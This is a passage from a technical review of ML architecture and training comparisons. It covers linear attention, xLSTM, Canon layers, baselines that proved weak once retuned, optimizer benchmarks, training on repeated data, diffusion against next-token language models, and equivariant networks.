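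This advantage should depend on the length of the training windows, which were 8,192 tokens in the main experiments. According to a formula from Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to the rest of a transformer's compute, where n is the window length and d is the width of the network. With 8,192-token windows, attention adds 67 percent in a network 1,024 wide, but only 17 percent in one 4,096 wide. If the xLSTM leads mainly because its layers need less compute, its lead should shrink as models get wider and grow as windows get longer.

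The experiment has other weaknesses. Both designs used a training recipe derived from one for the xLSTM, which may have favoured the xLSTM, and some of the researchers work for NXAI, a company that develops it. They compared loss and speed, but a model can match another's average loss and still recall earlier text poorly, since most words are predictable from the few before them.

The xLSTM that Beck and colleagues tested keeps little of the standard LSTM beyond the gates and a memory of fixed size. It drops the dependence on the previous output, as Feng and colleagues did, and alternates its memory layers with feed-forward layers like a transformer's. The memory is now a matrix. For each token, the network computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers, and adds their product to the matrix. To read from memory, it multiplies the matrix by a query, which returns mostly the values whose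 keys resemble that query. The xLSTM takes keys, values and queries from the transformer's design, so it is about as much a simplified transformer as an improved LSTM.

### Rankings that change with scale

Other researchers arrived at the same kind of memory from the transformer's side and called it linear attention, because its cost grows in proportion to the length of the text. The cost of standard attention grows with the square of the length. Early versions did badly. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten designs, mostly variants of the transformer, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. Among them were Performer, an early linear-attention model, and a model that replaced attention with lightweight convolutions. These are the held-out losses:

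| Parameters, approximate | Transformer | Lightweight convolution | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| 60 million | 2.02 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| 220 million | 1.75 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| 740 million | 1.61 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| 2.3 to 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 1.75 | not trained |

The convolutional model nearly tied the standard transformer at the smallest size, where the gap was 0.03, but trailed it by 0.26 at the largest. Some rankings reversed. The Evolved Transformer, a design produced by automated search, was slightly ahead of the standard transformer at the smallest size but 0.06 behind at the largest. The standard transformer improved faster with compute than any other design, though it wasn't the best at every size.

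Models with the same loss can also perform differently on other tasks. A language version of MLP-Mixer with 2.9 billion parameters and a transformer with 740 million both had a loss of 1.61. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the transformer scored 86.4 and the Mixer 57.3. Many of these tests require comparing two passages, which is difficult for a network that mixes words in a fixed pattern.

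Tay and colleagues trained every design with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and number of steps. This makes the runs comparable, but it may also explain some of the poor scaling, since the earlier ResNet experiments showed how much training settings taken from another design can hurt performance. Newer linear-attention models have done much better than Performer, so Performer's results shouldn't count against linear attention as a whole.

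### What a small convolution adds

Much of the later improvement in linear attention may come from a very simple component. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, noticed that language models have no cheap way to pass information between neighbouring words. Even to combine the two halves of a name, a transformer has to use attention over the whole text. Allen-Zhu added what he calls Canon layers, which mix each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it:

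h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3)

Each number in the representation has its own learned weights w. This is a small convolution, one of the oldest neural network components, and it increased the number of parameters by less than half a percent.

He tested it on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, using models no larger than the smallest GPT-2. In one task, the prompt lists links between items in random order, and the model has to name the item a given number of links after a starting item, without writing down the intermediate steps. Gated linear attention, the simplest of the modern linear models, could follow only one link by itself but four with Canon layers. With these layers, it overtook Mamba2, a state-space model (another recurrent design with a fixed-size memory), and came close to Gated DeltaNet, which has a more elaborate rule for updating its memory.

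Mamba2 contained a similar convolution. When Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba2's performance fell to that of plain linear attention. This suggests that much of Mamba2's advantage came from the convolution and not from its state-space machinery. Researchers who had compared Mamba2 with linear attention without a convolution could easily have credited the state-space machinery by mistake.

Canon layers, a small component, closed the gap between simple and elaborate linear models. They also improved transformers, which could then follow two to four times as many links as before. When every design had Canon layers, transformers could still follow two to four times as many links as the linear models, though the linear models stored about 40 percent more facts per parameter.

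### The comparison at 8 billion parameters

Results from such small models may not hold for large ones. An early check on real text, using models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, was inconclusive because changing only the random seed moved some scores by 2 to 4 points, as much as most differences between designs. Allen-Zhu (2026) therefore did 64 larger training runs in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, with up to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. He tuned the learning rate of every model and gave the linear models equal memory. He also improved gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet by shrinking an oversized gate and using the freed parameters elsewhere.

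The table shows scores for the 8-billion-parameter models after training on a trillion tokens. The first two score columns give averages over 13 standard tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense. The last two give scores on questions about a passage in the prompt.

| Model | Standard tests | With Canon | Questions on a passage | With Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 67.7 | 64.7 | 64.8 |
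| Mamba2 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Gated linear attention | 67.6 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 68.0 | 68.2 | 61.3 | 62.1 |

On the standard tests, all the linear models match or slightly beat the plain transformer. With Canon layers, simple linear attention is within 0.2 points of Gated DeltaNet, and their training losses are almost identical throughout.

Canon layers helped linear attention less as the models grew. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, linear attention with Canon layers reached the plain version's final score with 62 percent fewer tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, 40 percent fewer at 3 billion and 24 percent fewer at 8 billion. For a fixed model size, compute is proportional to tokens, so the compute-equivalent gain fell from 2.6 to 1.7 to 1.3. For transformers, it stayed between about 1.3 and 1.5. The benefit of Canon layers therefore seems to depend on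 scale in linear attention but not in transformers, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Recall from the prompt

The linear models did worse on questions about a passage, and a simpler test shows why. Allen-Zhu wrote five sentences, each giving a person's year of birth, scattered them through unrelated text from Wikipedia, and asked for one of the years. Choosing at random among the five would be right 20 percent of the time. These are the results with 8 billion parameters:

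| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% (with Canon) | 50.2% |

Smaller linear models had trouble with fewer unrelated tokens. The worst of those with 1.3 billion parameters scored 72.5 percent with only 500, although these models had trained on longer windows than the transformers.

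The memory has more than enough room for five birth years. In the 8-billion-parameter linear models it holds about 34 million numbers, which at 16 bits each could in principle store a random text of more than 30 million tokens. But every token between the birth years and the question also writes to the same matrix. If keys are random lists of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1, two of them typically overlap by about 0.09, so a query for one stored value also returns a little of every other. After 500 further tokens, these fragments add up to about twice the size of the value. A network can avoid this by storing unimportant words only weakly, but it has to learn to identify those words without having seen the question.

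This would also explain why linear models do so well on a popular test of long-text recall, in which researchers hide one odd sentence, such as a "magic number", in ordinary text. Every model scored above 99 percent when the other text was 500 tokens long. An odd sentence is easier to recognize as worth storing than a birth year in a biography. Allen-Zhu leaves open whether much longer training or better data would teach linear models to recall ordinary facts. These models reach their limit well beyond the 100 tokens at which the LSTM stopped improving in 2020, but they have the same kind of weakness.

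Attention was not enough for slightly harder questions. When the prompt gave a person's birth year only indirectly, by stating that it was the same as someone else's, nearly every model did no better than random guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers did better only when the prompt contained no unrelated text, and then they were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing.

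### Hybrids

Many developers now combine recurrent or linear layers with standard attention, as in Jamba, Falcon-H1 and Qwen3-Next. Allen-Zhu cites an earlier study of 8-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, in which Mamba2 was poor at looking up phone book entries and adding attention layers helped. He suggests that linear layers supply knowledge and handle very short contexts, while attention retrieves information from further back.

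*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that attention does the looking up in hybrid models, but that the linear recurrent layers help construct the query and so influence what attention retrieves. If so, the recurrent layers contribute to recall even though they are unreliable at it on their own. Old and new designs can complement each other as well as compete, because the recurrent layers' fixed-size memory reduces the computation needed to process long texts, and a few attention layers can make up for much of what that memory loses.

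## How many reported advances survive a well-tuned older baseline?

When researchers retrained the 2015 ResNet with a modern recipe, about half of its gap to a newer transformer disappeared. Other published comparisons may also use a poorly tuned baseline, because the inventors of a new method usually run the experiments on the older one too. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's scores vary across settings, such as the learning rate, with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher tries 100 settings for the new method and 5 for the old one, and reports the best score of each, the new method will come out ahead by 1.3 points on average.

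A comparison can mislead in other ways too:

- The new method comes with a stronger network or better data augmentation, and gets the credit for the improvement.
- It takes more compute per training step, but the researcher counts only the steps.
- The researcher copies the old method's score from an earlier paper that used it badly.
- The test covers only one scale, or stops before training is complete.

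Researchers have found all of these problems by repeating published comparisons under more equal conditions.

### Re-tests from 2017 to 2021

By 2017 several newer recurrent networks had beaten the LSTM at predicting words in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM with two of them, the recurrent highway network and a design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. They gave all three the same number of parameters and used a program to search for the best settings, which took about 1,500 training runs for one of the LSTMs. These are the perplexities, where lower is better, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters:

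| Design | Best earlier result | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first of the three designs. It probably gained the most from tuning because the inventors of the other two had already tuned them during development. On a second dataset, an LSTM with settings borrowed from the Penn Treebank scored 76.3, slightly worse than the highway network's 75.6 (lower is better). With settings chosen for that dataset, the LSTM scored 65.9.

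A more extreme case comes from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested two objectives from 2006 and twelve newer methods, using the same network and an equal amount of automatic tuning for each. They measured how often a photograph's nearest neighbour showed the same kind of object. The contrastive loss scored 68.1 percent on birds, slightly above every newer method. The best newer methods beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on products, so the field had made some progress, but far less than the papers claimed.

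Some of the low scores for the old objectives seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and set an important parameter to 1, when the best value is about 0.1. Later researchers cited those scores instead of running the old objectives themselves. Most also used the test images to decide when to stop training. A widely cited 2017 paper used a network that, before any training on birds, was already 7.6 points more accurate than the networks its competitors used.

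Simple methods won more clearly in research on recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce the results of only seven. Tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users chose, often beat six of those seven. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for one neural method. A follow-up paper, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. Weak baselines had spread because researchers compared new neural methods with earlier ones that had beaten only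 poorly tuned alternatives.

The re-tests are good evidence that published comparisons can be unreliable. But these three fields used small datasets by today's standards, so the re-tests are weak evidence about what happens when data is abundant.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer, using more data and larger models, with about 223 million parameters. They implemented the changes in the same codebase and kept the training settings almost entirely fixed. Most changes made no meaningful difference or made performance worse. Most of those that helped were minor, added parameters or computation, or had been developed in that codebase, which suggests that some gains depend on details of the software.

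Fixed settings could have handicapped the new designs. Narang and colleagues checked this for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, by trying 25 other configurations. Only two improved it, and the better one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard transformer's 2.182. They did not check the other designs this way.

### Newer transformer modifications

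In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 modifications, nearly all of them newer, and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and averaged its scores on 12 standard tests. To measure chance variation, they trained the baseline three times with different random seeds and found that its average score had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

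Six of the 19 modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. But even if none of the 19 had any effect, there would be about a 62 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent significance test. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two remained significant. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalization layers, gained 0.7. When they enlarged the models to 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down for all three seeds they tried.

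Zhao and colleagues conclude that most modifications do not transfer, but their results at 3 billion parameters are more favourable to the modifications than that conclusion suggests. All seven promising modifications that completed training at that size beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, including two whose gains had been within the noise at 1.2 billion. Zhao's team trained this baseline only once, so an unlucky run could explain part of the lead, but probably not all of it if chance variation was similar to that in the smaller models. Several of these modifications probably help a little, but a single run of each at 1.2 billion parameters was not enough to detect it. The team also did not tune any of the modifications individually, so any unfairness probably favoured the older design.

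Some failures were hard to see from the loss. One modification, sigmoid attention, had a loss only 2.4 percent higher than the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the tests.

### Optimizers

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW has been the standard choice for language models for years, but the inventors of newer optimizers often claim to reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that many of these claims came from comparisons with AdamW using settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many of the new optimizers were supposed to provide.

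They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives in the same way. Starting from settings similar to those in each optimizer's original paper, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. The best settings differed even between similar optimizers. For example, weight decay worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for the optimizer Lion, so using the same value for both would have made at least one perform worse.

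Wen and colleagues also fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and used it to calculate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each alternative's loss. Since the model size is the same, dividing that number by the tokens the alternative used gives the compute-equivalent gain, apart from any difference in compute per training step.

No optimizer had a gain above 1.4. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. Their gain was about 1.3 for models with up to 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, Muon no longer improved the average score on standard tests (67.0, compared with 67.2 for AdamW). Each step with these optimizers can also take up to 10 percent more computation, even in an efficient implementation, which could cancel most of a gain of 1.1.

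The loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed late in training, when researchers normally lower the learning rate, which makes the loss drop. Someone who compared the optimizers before the end of a run could have picked the wrong one.

Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time and found that two variants of AdamW did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. Semenov's most thorough tests used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000, which suited their larger set of chips. Small batches give noisy adjustments, and the AdamW variants are good at averaging out noise. Both rankings could be correct for the hardware each group had.

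### An advantage that came mostly from the schedule

In June 2026 Ayush Tambde reported that a modified mLSTM, an LSTM with the same kind of matrix memory as the xLSTM, was much better at recalling information. The modified version evens out the strength of the stored patterns before each read from the matrix. In *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) reproduced the improvement, then tested how much of it depended on the learning-rate schedule.

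The task was to recall which symbol had appeared with another in a sequence that was 80 percent noise. A network's accuracy typically stayed near 3 percent for a long time, then suddenly rose above 90 percent, so Aquino-Michaels counted how many of 16 runs had made this jump by training step 2,000.

| Design | Learning rate | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | Falls over 2,000 steps, as in the original | 9 of 16 |
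| Standard | Falls over 2,000 steps, as in the original | 3 of 16 |
| Standard | Constant | 8 of 16 |
| Standard | Falls over 4,000 steps | 11 of 16 |
| Modified | Constant | 13 of 16 |

Under the original schedule, the learning rate became very small before many of the standard networks could make the jump to solving the task. With a slower decline, they beat the published result for the modified design. The modified design also took about six times as long per step. Given the same time as the modified design needed for 2,000 steps, the standard design solved the task in 14 of 16 runs with a constant learning rate.

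The modification did help when both designs had the same schedule, and it made the network easier to tune. On a harder version of the task with a low learning rate, the modified network solved the task in six of eight runs, while the standard design never did. This is useful to a researcher who can do only a few trial runs. When Aquino-Michaels phased out the modification near the end of training, 12 of 16 runs finished as ordinary mLSTMs with at least 95 percent accuracy, so the standard design can do the task but is harder to train. These networks had only about 78,000 parameters, so the result may not apply to large language models.

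### Can researchers predict which method will win?

Unfair comparisons would do less damage if experts could recognize a good method without running it. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions to test this ability. Each describes an artificial dataset and three training setups, and asks which setup will get the best test result. They had already run the setups, and used only questions where the same setup won across ten random seeds.

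Ten machine-learning researchers each answered 50 of the questions. They averaged 51 percent correct and the best scored 66 percent, while random guessing would give 33 percent. If a person knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, 51 percent corresponds to knowing about a quarter of them. The leading AI models scored about 76 percent, equivalent to knowing nearly two thirds. These AI models correctly answered 85 to 87 percent of questions about optimizers, but 58 to 61 percent of those where the setups differed only in the model's design.

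The AI models' answers also depended too little on the data. When Ren and colleagues changed only the dataset in a way that changed the winner, the models were right about half the time and often gave the same answer as before.

The experiments were small and artificial, and researchers might do better in their own specialties. But every question had a clear winner, whereas many published improvements are so small that they are hard to distinguish from chance. An expert's opinion that a new design should work is therefore a poor substitute for a fair test.

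### Advances that survive

Some modifications have held up well. Narang and colleagues found that gated activation functions, which let one part of a layer scale the output of another, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to as little as 1.789 with no extra computation. Training the baseline eight times as long had lowered its loss by 0.344. At that average rate, the improvement is worth about a third more training, and probably somewhat more because loss falls more slowly late in training. RMS norm, a simpler form of normalization, also lowered the loss, to 1.821, and made training steps about 5 percent faster.

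Both are now standard in language models, and Zhao and colleagues included them in their 2026 baseline. Once a modification succeeds, researchers stop testing it as a new idea and add it to the baseline for later ones, which makes the record of reported advances look worse than it is.

Mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small networks but use only a few for each token, also survived. In Narang and colleagues' re-test, one such model reached a loss of 1.785 with almost three times as many parameters as the baseline but only about 5 percent more computation. The transformer itself is a larger success. Melis and colleagues found that a well-tuned LSTM outperformed other recurrent networks, but LSTMs still fell behind transformers on long passages.

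Small independent gains multiply, so five improvements, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1, would together give a gain of 1.6. But improvements may overlap. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at 1.2 billion parameters, two changes to attention added 0.4 and 0.5 points separately, but only 0.2 when combined. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to multiply published gains without testing the combination.

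### A fairer procedure

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, propose a standard way to compare a new language-model design with an existing one:

1. Train both designs on the same data with the same tokenizer, at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP.
2. Choose how much to tune the new design. The cheapest option reuses the baseline's best model size, learning rate and batch size. A more thorough option searches for the best model size, and the fullest one also tunes the learning rate and batch size.
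3. Fit a curve to each design's losses, including a term for irreducible loss, and compare the curves.
4. Train models with a billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion tokens with longer context. Compare their performance on standard tests at the end of each stage, after the learning rate has finished falling.

Researchers publish their code, training logs and failed attempts with their results. Readers can then see whether the researchers tried only the successful design or chose it as the best of 20.

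The option in step 2 that needs the least compute favours the baseline, because the baseline's settings may not suit the new design. A win for the new design is therefore fairly convincing, but if it loses, the researcher should tune it before rejecting it. Tuning only small models isn't enough either. When Wang and colleagues trained one of their baselines on 150 billion tokens, the best learning rate was 3.6 times what their smaller runs had predicted. They had to search again, and the whole search took about 11 times as much compute as a single run with the chosen settings.

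The fitted curves predicted the loss of models trained with up to ten times the largest budget to within 0.5 percent. In the results for the larger models, however, lowering the loss by 0.5 percent would take about 13 percent more compute, which is as large as Muon's advantage over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The longer run in step 4 therefore matters especially when the predicted gain is small.

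### When the gain shrinks as compute grows

The gain of the best optimizers, including Muon, over AdamW fell from a factor of about 1.4 at 130 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Training the larger model takes about 85 times as much compute at the same number of tokens per parameter. The smaller model's figure would therefore overstate the gain to expect in a large training run.

The gain itself fell here, not just the gap in loss, which can narrow even when the gain is constant. If the gain levels off at 1.1, the new optimizer would still be worth using as long as its extra cost per step were small enough. For a run that costs 10 million dollars with AdamW, a gain of 1.1 would save about 900,000 dollars before subtracting that extra cost. The gain could also fall below 1, which would make AdamW the better choice.

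Two points are too few to tell which will happen. A straight line through them on logarithmic axes reaches a gain of 1 after about six times more compute. But the 1.1 is rounded, and a true value between 1.05 and 1.15 would put the required increase in compute anywhere from 2 to 23 times. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

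That prediction may understate Muon's benefit at larger scales. For the largest models, Wen and colleagues estimated the best settings from smaller runs. They checked these estimates with a full search for AdamW but not for Muon, so poorer tuning could explain part of the decline in Muon's advantage. For a given model size, the advantage of Muon, Soap and another matrix-based optimizer also grew with the number of training tokens, so a large model trained on a lot of text might benefit more than predicted. The developers of Kimi K2, a large language model, chose a version of Muon, and Wang and colleagues combined Muon with AdamW for their ArchSpace baselines. These choices suggest that experienced developers still expect Muon to help at larger scales, although they are not controlled tests.

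## When does the choice of method still decide the result?

The choice of method matters more when researchers can add compute but not fresh data, because a poor method wastes examples that they can't replace. In most of the comparisons so far, they could add both. The choice can also matter when data is plentiful, if the problem has an exact symmetry that a designer can build into the network.

### Training on the same text many times

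Compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used to train language models grows fourfold. Text is already scarce in some languages. After filtering, a large web collection may hold only about 100 million tokens of Basque or Slovenian. The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times.

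Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers to find out how well this works. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Later passes helped less. They describe the decline with a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

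effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* determines how quickly repetition loses its value. With R* estimated at about 15, four passes are worth as much as 3.7 times the original amount of unique text and 16 passes about 10.5 times, but no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

That ceiling depends on the training recipe. Models that see the same text too often start to memorize it, and their held-out loss rises. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that regularization could prevent this, but they did not tune it. Kim and colleagues tuned it, using only 200 million training tokens. With the standard recipe, their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. When they also raised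 weight decay, which for the largest models meant about 30 times the usual value, each larger model did better than the one before.

They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. The last two columns show how many times more text the standard recipe would need to match each result.

| Recipe | Estimated best loss | Data gain, extrapolated | Data gain, measured |
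|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.2 | 3.75 |

The extrapolated figures assume infinitely large models and ensembles, so the measured ones are more reliable. The best measured result came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Running several models for every prediction takes a lot of computation, but Kim and colleagues avoided most of it by using an ensemble of eight small models to generate extra training text for a single small model. That model kept 83 percent of the improvement.

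Both techniques are old. Banko and Brill had found that voting helped their learners only on very small corpora. Language modelling with 200 million tokens is similar, because separately trained models still make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 for all three recipes. If that holds, the better recipes reduce the data needed by the same factor at every scale. But they describe these fits as noisy, and the largest language models train on thousands of times more text.

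Tuning matters even more than these results suggest, because the best settings change with scale. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, searched for the best weight decay in 110 combinations of model size, data and passes. In their fit, a model ten times larger needs 2.5 times the weight decay, and ten times as many passes need 4.6 times. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe with fixed settings reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP and then got worse with more compute. With adjusted settings and ensembling, the loss was 3.27 at that budget and below 3.20 at ten times the budget. Batch size matters too, according to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), but the best batch size can require so many sequential training steps that a run would take too long to be practical.

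*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train the members of an ensemble with less computation. The method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during a run, saves a copy of the model at each low point, and trains each new copy partly to imitate the previous one. Averaging the copies gave a data gain of about 12.9 after 960 passes over 100 million tokens. An ordinary ensemble of eight models had already reached about 10, so most of the gain did not depend on the new technique. These multiples use a different baseline from Kim and colleagues', so the two sets are not comparable.

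### Diffusion against next-token prediction

A bigger change of method is to replace next-token prediction with masked diffusion. A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens in a text and learns to predict them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To generate text, it starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps. Each training pass over a text hides different tokens, so the same text gives the model a new prediction task.

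Earlier studies found that, with fresh data, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as next-token models to reach the same loss. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on limited data. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. Using Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, they estimated R* at about 30 for next-token models and about 500 for diffusion models.

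They also estimated how much compute diffusion needs before it performs better. The amount grows with the number of unique tokens to the power 2.17, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much compute. For 100 million tokens, the amount is about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. For 10 trillion, the formula gives more than 10^30, far beyond any training run. This last estimate extrapolates very far from the data, but it suggests that diffusion's advantage is confined to small collections of text.

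Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, estimate that diffusion models get about three times as much out of unique data as next-token models, because a diffusion model with 500 million unique tokens did about as well as a next-token model with 1.5 billion. In a larger test, they trained one model of each kind, both with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, and the diffusion model overtook the next-token model on coding problems. They estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as a next-token model to reach its best performance. When unique text was plentiful, the next-token model stayed ahead.

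The main objection is that the next-token models were poorly regularized. Both teams used the customary weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found much too weak for repeated data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters:

| Weight decay | Loss, next-token | Loss, diffusion |
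|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped both models, and the diffusion model's lead of 0.28 disappeared. The loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the next-token model isn't necessarily better. Xu and colleagues treat the result as a tie.

Scores on standard tests show the same pattern. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. An ordinary next-token model averaged 46.8 percent on six tests, and a diffusion model averaged 48.1. The next-token model scored 48.0, almost the same as diffusion, when some of its input was randomly hidden. Diffusion's advantage therefore seems to come from the random hiding, which a next-token model can use too. The next-token model scored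 50.0 with stronger weight decay and 51.3 with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

Ni and colleagues had tried dropout and hiding some of the input, and found that neither closed the gap. The results may differ partly because the teams applied dropout in different layers. Gao and colleagues got their best result from dropout in the feed-forward layers, while dropout in the attention layers, which Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried, barely improved test scores. Neither team that ran the re-tests tuned its diffusion models as thoroughly as its next-token models, which weakens the comparison. Both also used less text than the 10-billion-token experiment on code, which nobody seems to have repeated with strong regularization.

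Most of the threefold data gain probably came from comparing against a weak baseline, but a smaller gain remains over a stronger one. Xu and colleagues randomly hid parts of the input to a next-token model that already had strong weight decay, and they estimate that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much text. For anyone with limited data, the training recipe matters more than the choice between diffusion and next-token prediction.

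### Problems with a known symmetry

A water molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces, but the force on each atom has a direction, so turning the molecule by 90 degrees turns every force with it. A network is equivariant if its predictions follow this rule automatically. In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g, which means that rotating the input and then predicting gives the same answer as predicting and then rotating the output. Convolution applies the same idea to shifts across an image.

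An ordinary network has to learn the rule from molecules in many orientations. Researchers can help by adding rotated copies to the training data, which takes almost no compute. Does building the rule into the network still help when data and compute are abundant?

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one on simulated collisions between solid objects, using budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP and practically unlimited data. The equivariant transformer's loss was about half that of the ordinary transformer at every budget. The compute exponents were 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping margins of error, so the advantage may well be constant.

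According to the fitted curves, the ordinary transformer would need roughly 10 to 20 times as much compute to match the equivariant one. But equivariant operations run less efficiently on current chips, so two models with the same number of operations could differ tenfold in training time. Most of the advantage could disappear in practice unless programmers write faster code. In a separate test with limited data, adding rotated copies of the training examples made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one, provided it trained for thousands of passes.

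Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much larger effect. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict the energies and forces of molecules. In all four, atoms pass information to their neighbours, but the networks represent geometry differently.

| Network | Geometry built into the design | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss |
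|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotation rule | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed shapes that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

The exponents differ so much that each tenfold increase in eSEN's compute multiplies its compute-equivalent gain over the unconstrained network by about 70. The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. Training the unconstrained network on rotated copies did not change its compute exponent.

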